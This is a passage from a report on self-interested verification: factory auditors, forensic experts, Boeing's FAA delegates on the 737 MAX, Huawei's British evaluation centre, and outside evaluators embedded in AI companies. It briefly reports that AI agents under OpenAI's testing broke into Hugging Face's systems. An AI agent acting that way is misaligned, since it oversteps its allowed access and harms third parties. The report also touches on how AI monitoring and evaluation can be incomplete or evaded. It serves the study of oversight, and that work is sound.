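The 8% gap looks small compared with the distortion in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the factories that paid usually had little say in the arrangement. The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and it probably chose the auditing company as well. In Gujarat, the plant could shop around for an auditor who would report what it wanted. If that accounts for the difference, letting a company choose its verifier does more harm than having it pay. This is only a guess, because the two settings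 differ in so many other ways, but it fits Duflo and colleagues' account, in which auditors win business by being known as lenient.

### Experts who take their client's side

None of these results shows whether the auditors lied or sincerely saw things their client's way. Forensic psychology offers better evidence. American courts use psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous an offender is, and either side can hire one. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) reports that in real cases, experts for the state gave much higher scores on a psychopathy checklist than experts for the defence. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, which could produce that gap even if every expert were objective.

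In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues studied experts whom lawyers had not chosen. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The researchers attracted experienced practitioners by first offering them free training, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

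The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those on the other side, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. On the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist scored out of 40, the gap was about three points in each of the three main cases, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The experts had received $400 and had only a 15-minute talk before they began, a weaker tie than a contract that an evaluator hopes to renew every year.

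The effect was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99R. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* attributes this to the Static-99R's more structured design, which leaves less to the expert's judgment. Scoring the PCL-R requires clinical impressions of someone's personality. In the AI monitoring test, an engineer's loyalty is unlikely to change the count of planted actions that raised an alert, out of 100, but it could easily affect whether the engineer believes the company's excuse for the four misses.

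Even a structured score needs interpreting. Chevalier and colleagues later surveyed 109 experts about how they report Static-99R scores, and examined whether their choice of comparison group reflects the side they work for. Palo Alto University's account, *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, concludes that it appears to. Because the survey covered working experts, lawyers may again have chosen people who already favoured one approach.

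The experts in the experiment didn't recognise the bias in themselves. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent them their scores to compare with others', but many still thought it was other people who were vulnerable. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist at the University of South Florida, described the attitude to Pacific Standard as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". Moore and colleagues' idea of moral seduction would predict this response, which suggests that asking verifiers to declare themselves impartial won't achieve much.

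The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* adds that some of the experts showed no sign of bias. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it showed how far apart the two sides' experts were, but not which side's had moved further from the right answer. Some experts may have hoped the same lawyers would hire them again, so it is hard to separate that motive from loyalty to a side.

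### Salaried engineers and firms competing for clients

None of the four studies compared an overseer's own staff with contractors. The S&P result applies most clearly to firms that compete for clients, because ratings rose only for issuers that offered the most business or most needed a good grade. Random assignment and central payment in Gujarat address the same problem by preventing clients from hiring a more lenient firm. An engineer on the overseer's payroll has no such client, so these remedies would add little.

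A salary doesn't help as much if the employer competes for business. The supply-chain auditors were employees of an auditing company and still reported less when the factory paid that company. Distance from the sales side may help. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on a single credit rating agency. A business-oriented team there rated complex bundles of debt, and a surveillance team monitored them. The surveillance team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

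The forensic experiment is relevant to anyone who feels they are on a side, whoever employs them. A company employee who makes findings for a regulator, or a company engineer on loan to one, could favour the company without noticing. The overseer's own engineers could be biased against the company and report defects that aren't there, just as prosecution experts may overrate the danger. The pass formula leaves out these false alarms. If there were many, the company would spend time answering them, and people might discount reports of real defects.

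The results on training and repeat visits apply directly to salaried staff, and there is similar evidence from government. Short and colleagues cite research in which public inspectors gave milder penalties to sites they knew. They also cite studies in which public inspectors became less strict with experience, whereas the private auditors in their own study reported more violations as they gained experience. It therefore isn't safe to assume that long service will make an overseer's engineers tougher.

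Back-checks are the Gujarat remedy most likely to be useful for an overseer's own staff. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Gujarat's history also supports this, since the state already had public inspectors before 1996 and its High Court brought in private auditors because those inspections seemed to be failing.

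## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

Before airlines can fly a new American aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that the design meets federal safety rules. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking, much of it to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing pays the employees who check its aircraft for the FAA, whereas the auditors in Gujarat worked for a separate firm.

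In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. The most detailed account of how the FAA approved the aircraft is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republican members called it "partisan". But it relies heavily on records from Boeing and the FAA. It also draws on the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign aviation officials, and on a timeline from the Office of Inspector General (2020) at the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA.

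### From individual designees to a company unit

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but an FAA contact oversaw each engineer's work. A former Boeing safety engineer who had served under both systems told the Seattle Times that these engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that the newer system lacked this check.

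The FAA created the newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, in 2005 and had it fully running by 2009. It lets a company run a unit of employees who make findings for the FAA. Because Boeing had long experience of delegated work, it could appoint its own unit members with little FAA involvement. Boeing also paid and supervised the unit's roughly 1,500 members. Huawei's engineers do similar work on the company's telecoms equipment in Britain, but under a British oversight board.

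A unit member could find that a part or system met the FAA's requirements. The FAA was then supposed to review the riskier findings before certifying the whole design. It meant to delegate the checking of well-understood, low-risk designs and have its own engineers check anything new or critical to safety.

Boeing managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between unit members and FAA specialists, partly because the specialists had been getting too many questions. According to the international review, as cited by the House Transportation Committee, unit members could contact the FAA's Boeing office only for technical help with an accepted way of showing compliance. The reviewers concluded that this stopped unit members from raising concerns freely.

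The same reviewers counted 45 staff in that office, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That is one FAA employee for every 33 unit members, or one engineer for every 62. The inspector general counted 42 staff in 2020, and World of Aviation gives 47 from a later audit. Some of the engineers were new to the work, and they had their own certification tasks besides oversight. An earlier audit had found that the FAA's oversight of delegated units often caught paperwork errors and missed safety issues.

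The FAA could remove a unit member for poor work, but removals were rare, and one under the older system took more than three years. Enforcement against Boeing led to a settlement that took effect in January 2016. The settlement barred the unit's top two officials from advocating for the company because FAA investigators had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing.

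In a November 2016 Boeing survey of its unit members, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a finding. Two senior managers on the 737 MAX later told committee staff that they had known of the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

### How MCAS got through

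Boeing began the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on the existing 737 and mounted them further forward and higher up. This made the nose more likely to keep rising when it was already high, which increased the risk of a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

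In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, compared with a typical reaction time of about four seconds, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the slow reaction in a design document in 2015 and kept the note in revisions up to 2018. Several of the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the FAA knew about the slow reaction, but none told the agency because no rule specifically required them to.

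In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to keep calling it MCAS internally but describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A unit member they consulted approved the plan. Boeing has since told the committee that it disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name many times and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA this information, and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. But the inspector general found that because Boeing presented MCAS as a modification that would rarely activate, FAA engineers didn't examine it in detail.

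In December 2015 a unit member asked colleagues whether one failed sensor could make MCAS malfunction. Boeing kept the one-sensor design. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign of the airliner's version of MCAS that let it activate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6. The chief project engineer approved it without knowing that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish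 whether the pilot knew about it.

That June, MCAS kept activating during a test flight and the test pilot struggled to keep the aircraft in trim. A unit member questioned whether pilots could counteract it. Boeing made minor adjustments and decided that there was "No real requirement violation". Another employee, who advised unit members, asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading. A colleague answered, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Neither concern reached the FAA.

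The FAA also delegated more of the checks over time, from 28 of 87 certification tasks on the project in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It initially kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it handed approval of one to Boeing, and in January 2017 it sent the other back for corrections and let Boeing approve the final version. It certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

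The FAA did have some of the information. Its offices differed in what they knew about the redesign before the first crash:

| FAA office | Its job | What it knew of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification Office | Flight tests | Its staff knew, because the redesign affected their tests, but they didn't tell the other offices |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing Boeing's unit | Nothing, because Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans |
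| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training | Nothing |

On both flights that crashed, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

### Concerns that no rule required anyone to report

Boeing's employees had noticed the main weaknesses: the single sensor, the repeated activations and the slow reaction of at least one pilot. In the terms of the earlier model, they had found much of what mattered, but information was lost between finding and reporting. This could happen without bribery because unit members took their doubts to colleagues, who often reassured them, and the rules required them to make a finding on compliance but not to report their doubts. Similarly, if the rules required an AI company's employee to report only whether monitoring covered every agent on the company's list, the employee could certify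 that it did without mentioning that some agents seemed to be missing from the list.

Stricter enforcement of the existing rules probably wouldn't have helped. After the first crash, the FAA's Boeing office drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS and found no "noncompliances". *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but they still ended up with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

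The international reviewers thought that FAA specialists would have caught the problem if they had known all the details. They expected that the FAA would have demanded a formal issue paper on MCAS, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. The project produced 88 issue papers, none of them specifically about MCAS. However, the reviewers made this judgement with hindsight, and PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that they also found the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. According to the FAA's draft review, an independent reader could not have understood from Boeing's safety assessment alone how MCAS worked with the aircraft's other systems.

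### Why the FAA delegates

There are strong practical reasons to delegate certification to a manufacturer's engineers. They know the product better than any visiting official, which is also why aviation authorities in other countries delegate to them. Certification also takes a lot of work. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787, an earlier airliner, said certifying it took 200,000 hours. At 1,800 hours a year each, that would occupy all 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office full-time for more than four and a half years. According to FAA data that the inspector general quotes, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

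Defenders of delegation can also cite the safety record of U.S. airlines. From 2010 to 2018, they flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger fatality. Over two decades, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95%. If Boeing's unit members had routinely approved dangerous designs, that record would probably have been worse.

That argument has limits. Airliners stay in service for decades, so many of those flying in that period had designs the FAA certified before the company-run units existed. The record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. It counts only deaths on American airlines, so it excludes the two 737 MAX crashes. As with financial audits, a good record may mean only that serious defects were rare. The House Transportation Committee thinks the record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

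A better argument for delegation is that the FAA's own staff failed in a similar way. Its flight-test staff, who were paid by the government, knew about the redesign but didn't tell the colleagues who needed to know. Moving the same tasks to the FAA without fixing its internal communication might have changed little.

Three unions representing FAA staff and other aviation workers had made the opposite case in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. They objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut FAA engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued that a company with a large financial incentive would not always make the right findings, and that audits months or years after an approval were unlikely to catch the mistakes. The unions had jobs to protect, but their point about audits doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and passengers may already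 be flying on an aircraft by the time an auditor finds a flaw in its design.

### FAA engineers who objected

In some cases FAA engineers reported a problem and their own managers overruled them. While the FAA was certifying the 787, one of its engineers proposed a steel container around the aircraft's lithium batteries in case they caught fire. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which saw no need for an enclosure. After two battery incidents involving fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a steel container vented to the outside.

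On the 737 MAX, FAA specialists worried that fragments from a broken engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. Eighteen FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, recommended against accepting the design, but FAA management accepted it. In 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected Boeing's removal of copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing appealed, and management reversed the decision a week later. By then Boeing had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, and one FAA official told the committee that the cost of scrapping them put managers under great pressure. The committee doesn't link the cable or the foil to any accident, so the managers may have judged those risks correctly. But it found no substantive rebuttal of the specialists' objections to the cable design.

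A survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2019 and 2020 suggests that many saw such pressure as normal. In the aircraft certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy weapons to a knife fight. Only a quarter of the staff invited responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

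The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing also "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests that the FAA itself ran to measure how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA was then deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again, and both had good reason to be careful. Government engineers aren't paid by the company they check, but that doesn't protect their findings from a manager who wants to keep the company on schedule.

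### The 2020 law and its results

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For makers of large aircraft, the Act requires the FAA to approve each new unit member individually. This restores part of the older system, although Boeing still employs and pays its unit members. Under the Act, companies may not stop unit members from talking to the FAA. It is also illegal for a supervisor to interfere with their work, for example by threatening them or giving them conflicting duties, and the FAA can impose civil penalties.

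The inspector general's 2021 audit came too soon to judge the new law. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, but doubted that the agency's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk safety concerns in Boeing's unit. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the audit's conclusion that "much work remains".

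The Act also required a panel of outside experts to examine how manufacturers ran their units, and the panel reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit's management, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who loses their job in a downturn. A ban on threats does little to stop a manager from retaliating with a smaller pay rise, because the manager can always give another reason for it.

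The FAA has since returned some powers to Boeing for a different task, issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It had taken over that task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production problems. In May 2025 the FAA renewed for three years Boeing's authorisation to run its unit. That September it let Boeing issue some of the certificates for both models again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's unit issuing them in alternate weeks.

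Boeing's unit members and the FAA's inspectors alternate weeks, so their defect reports can be compared. If the two groups are equally strict, they should report about the same number of defects per aircraft over time. The comparison would be rough, because Boeing knows in advance whose week it is and could hold back a troublesome aircraft until its own week. The FAA could reduce that problem by assigning aircraft at random, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors in Gujarat.

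## Huawei's engineers under a British oversight board

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its engineers searched for security flaws in the equipment that Huawei, a Chinese company, sold to British phone and broadband networks. Like the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, they worked for the company whose products they checked. But they also needed a high-level security clearance from the British state, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made the final decision on what they examined.

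Huawei's first big British customer was BT, which runs much of the country's telecoms network and signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) reports that officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but didn't tell ministers until 2006. Intelligence officials later warned that the Chinese state might exploit flaws in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic.

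At first BT managed this risk itself, with GCHQ's help. According to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013), the centre became necessary only when Huawei won contracts with other British operators. Huawei paid for the whole centre. It had a commercial reason to do so, since a good record in Britain might reassure other governments. Australia had shut the company out of a national broadband project, and American politicians distrusted it.

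### The dispute of 2013

The committee of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. When it learned that Huawei also employed the 22 staff, it called the arrangement "self-policing" and strongly recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. It thought self-policing was unlikely to provide, or appear to provide, enough assurance. If GCHQ couldn't employ the staff, the committee wanted it at least to audit their work, and the government to help select them.

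GCHQ preferred to keep the engineers as Huawei employees. It trusted the centre's director, who had spent 40 years in government service and controlled the centre's budget and hiring. It also saw advantages in using insiders, who could press Huawei's developers in China to write better code, whereas outside testing firms had too little influence on such a large company. Employees could also check Huawei's internal database of defects to see whether the developers had fixed a flaw, which Huawei almost never let outsiders do.

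The committee was unconvinced. It argued that better engineering would not protect Britain from deliberately planted flaws, and that GCHQ had compared Huawei's employees with private contractors when the proposal was to use GCHQ's own staff. It also argued that "almost never" implied Huawei sometimes gave outsiders access to the database, and that Huawei's commercial reasons for refusing other companies would not apply to GCHQ.

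But GCHQ is also a spy agency, and a list of unfixed flaws in equipment used in 140 countries would be valuable to it. So Huawei and its foreign customers had good reason to keep GCHQ's employees away from the database, though the centre's staff already worked closely with the agency.

Kim Darroch, the UK's National Security Adviser, settled the dispute in December 2013 with his review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*. He accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest but left the engineers on Huawei's payroll, mainly to preserve their access to equipment, code and design teams. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone who wasn't a Huawei employee. Darroch also worried that taxpayers might become liable for losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its British customers.

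The supplier agreements were probably the best of these reasons, because GCHQ could not waive them. But working for Huawei hadn't guaranteed the engineers access to its code. They needed both the code specific to each product and the code for the platform underneath, and Huawei began to release both only in March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened.

### The safeguards

Darroch did adopt the committee's fallback. He gave GCHQ more control over appointments and created an oversight board, which began work in 2014.

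GCHQ could already veto appointments through security vetting, and it now also chaired the panel that chose the centre's three most senior managers. The panel's choice had to be unanimous, so Huawei had a veto too. Its British subsidiary, Huawei UK, set the terms of employment. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* describes how the panel chose a new managing director, David Pollington of Microsoft, who then travelled to Shenzhen for Huawei to ratify the appointment. The government was pleased with the result but thought the process had taken too long.

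All the engineers needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which usually took about six months. Three recruits failed vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*. Vetting gave the state a say over every engineer, but it also made skilled people harder to find. Some recruits resigned when they saw the questionnaires. In 2014 the centre had 25 staff and four vacancies.

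The centre's managing director controlled spending within a yearly budget agreed with Huawei. GCHQ had assured the committee that the centre had full control over its technical staff, including their pay and bonuses. But the first outside audit found that Huawei UK's senior managers had been calculating the bonuses and telling the centre's managers only afterwards. The HCSEC Oversight Board rated this a low risk. Its remedy was for the centre's managers to review the final amounts, which left Huawei with some influence over the pay of the engineers who checked its products.

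The engineers reported their results directly to the network operators and GCHQ, as well as to Huawei's developers. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired the board, which reported every year to the National Security Adviser. In its first year, six of its eleven members came from government, two from network operators and three from Huawei, including the deputy chair and the centre's managing director. The board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. GCHQ also approved the centre's programme of work and assessed its engineers' competence, tasks that later passed to its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

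The government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. The auditors examined budgeting, staffing, purchasing, the planning and reporting of evaluations, and cooperation from the rest of Huawei. They repeatedly found no major concerns. The audit for 2017 did find that Huawei had missed the 12-week deadline on four requests for hardware, and that poor records made it hard to tell whether the centre had kept to its budget.

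These audits could not resolve the 2013 dispute because the board had excluded the quality of the technical work and the merits of the overall arrangement from their scope. A clean audit was evidence that the agreed controls worked, but an engineer could still have toned down a finding without the auditors noticing.

### What the engineers found

The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in 2015, and again in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. In 2018 it offered only "limited assurance", because of problems with how Huawei built its software and managed components from other suppliers.

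The board issued its most critical report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, in March 2019. It described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security, and said Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 5 in 2014, and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the report the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security that any national government had made.

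In one study, the centre's engineers compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. Huawei had intended the later version to include all its recent improvements. The engineers counted copies of OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting communications. A well-run product would contain few copies, all up to date, so that developers could fix a newly discovered flaw everywhere at once.

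| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Smaller fragments | From 10 releases | From 10 releases |

Huawei had clearly tidied up, but the later version still appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

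The engineers also examined functions that copy data from one part of memory to another. Unsafe versions don't check whether the data will fit, so an attacker may be able to overwrite adjacent memory. Huawei's own rules called for safe versions, but on a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to one common family of copying functions used unsafe ones.

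In some places, programmers had given a function a name containing "safe" but defined it to run the unsafe version. Someone who searched the code for approved names would have counted these calls as safe. The board suggested that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

### Was the inspected code the code in use?

Programmers write source code, which people can read. Build tools, including a compiler, turn it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The centre's engineers mostly reviewed source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. The review was good evidence about those networks only if Huawei had built the binaries from the source code that the engineers reviewed.

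Inspectors can test this by building the source code again with the same tools and settings, then comparing the result with the manufacturer's binary. In a well-controlled process, the two should match exactly or differ only in ways the inspectors can explain, such as an embedded date. The board called such a match "binary equivalence". If the binaries differ in other ways, the manufacturer's version may contain code the inspectors have never seen.

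At Huawei, a difference could also have many innocent causes. Some build tools could produce different binaries from identical source code. The virtual machines used to build software often still held files from earlier builds, and components with the same version number sometimes had different contents. The centre could not easily recreate many of these conditions in Banbury, so it could not tell a harmless difference from a planted one.

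Huawei's headquarters had also been sending the centre in Banbury only part of the source code. It sent everything again by the end of 2017, and the engineers noticed that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones. At least some of their earlier reviews had therefore covered only part of the product.

Huawei and the centre then tried to make the build repeatable for four products. By mid-2018 they had succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other software in British networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board had expected the work to cover all products by mid-2020. A year later it judged this impractical at any useful scale, and the centre and the NCSC agreed it would be better to redesign Huawei's build process from scratch.

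Even a perfect match would have shown only that the engineers had read the right code, not that the code was secure. Without a match, the binary could have contained a backdoor (a hidden way into the equipment) that did not appear in the code they had read. An overseer that tests a saved copy of an AI model needs similar proof that customers are using that copy, with the same filters and instructions.

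Guo Ping, then Huawei's rotating chairman, claimed that the 2019 report confirmed there were no backdoors in the company's equipment (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC had made the narrower statement that it did not believe the defects it had identified were the result of Chinese state interference. The board could not have confirmed that there were no backdoors, because it had no proof of which code was running.

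### Weak powers to force repairs

GCHQ first asked Huawei in 2010 to keep proper track of the code and tools that go into each build. In 2016 the centre reported that many problems remained, but Huawei rejected its findings. Later work showed that the centre had been right and that the problems existed across Huawei's product lines.

In September 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair a single product, and eventually chose the 4G base station. Huawei's reply mostly described its existing processes, and after another four weeks the company had made no substantive progress. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering. The board noted that Huawei had proposed a budget without a detailed plan, and that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

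The board could not tell operators what to buy, and it had no formal authority over Huawei's engineering outside Britain. In an extreme case, the NCSC could have directed repairs to equipment already in British networks, but it did not consider that a sustainable solution. Operators could also install products the centre had concerns about. One installed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, and by mid-2018 still hadn't upgraded to a version the centre could evaluate.

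In July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which restricted Huawei's access to chip technology and made the security of its future products harder to judge. The centre's findings also gave reason to doubt future products. In 2019 the NCSC had warned that Huawei's development practices were too inconsistent to assume that findings about existing products would apply to new ones.

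The centre continued to work after the ban. That September, the board reported that the engineers' capability had improved but still offered only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. A seventh report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, covers the centre's work in 2020 and 2021.

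### Why Huawei's employees reported so much

The committee seems to have been too pessimistic about self-policing, at least for ordinary defects. Engineers on Huawei's payroll documented its failings in embarrassing detail, and the board, including its Huawei members, agreed unanimously to publish them. Probably only a small share of such defects was suppressed, although nobody measured it.

These engineers had less reason to please their employer than most company staff do. They needed the state's clearance to keep their jobs, some had come from government, and their skills were scarce enough that they could probably have found other work. Huawei needed the government's confidence to keep selling to British networks. If it had punished engineers for their findings and the board had found out, the scandal could have hurt it more than the findings did. An AI company might behave differently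 if its overseer had no influence over its sales.

The state also had its own engineers, who could check what Huawei told them. On a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017, the NCSC discovered that Huawei wasn't properly managing some security-critical software from other suppliers. Support for some of it would end in 2020, but the products that contained it would stay in service longer. In Shanghai the following June, Huawei presented its process for managing such components. The NCSC chose OpenSSL as a test case and had Huawei's live development database searched for it. The results showed that Huawei allowed its developers to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known vulnerabilities.

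One of the board's objectives for the centre was to help Huawei's developers improve their work, which was partly why GCHQ had wanted insiders. But engineers who help repair a product may later have to judge their own repairs, which compromises what the IEEE standard calls technical independence.

The centre's record is much weaker evidence about deliberately planted flaws, which were the committee's main worry. Huawei could survive a report of bad programming, but proof of a planted backdoor might have ended its business in Britain and many other countries, so it would have had far more reason to suppress such a finding. Darroch concluded in 2013 that every vulnerability found by then could have been an honest mistake, and the NCSC took a similar view of the defects it described in 2019. Neither conclusion shows that there were no planted flaws.

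## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Unlike Huawei, which depended on the British government's confidence, AI companies rarely need an outside evaluator's approval to sell a model, and evaluators work with them mostly by invitation. Until September 2026, evaluators usually tested models from outside the company or reviewed documents it sent them. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to take in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company.

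In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

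Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page accord does not specify how the evaluations should work. The companies could still decide who evaluates them, for how long, and what the evaluators see.

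### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangements with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company's post, reports that employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the company's models are built.

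Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after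 the review.

Anthropic says that evaluators of advanced models must be free to publish. They must also have expertise, sufficient access, and economic and operational independence from the company. Anthropic's bottom tier does not meet that standard.

Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator is harder to reconcile with the independence condition. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's work would include testing models and checking whether they behave as intended, but in October the two companies were still negotiating access and reporting. Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic, so it could lose more from a harsh report than the evaluation is worth. If Anthropic also pays for the evaluation, Faculty will be in a similar position to the auditors in Gujarat whom the factories hired.

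Even METR's team may be too small to use all its access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, which may bias him, but the FAA's small office overseeing Boeing had a similar problem.

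### OpenAI's four agreements

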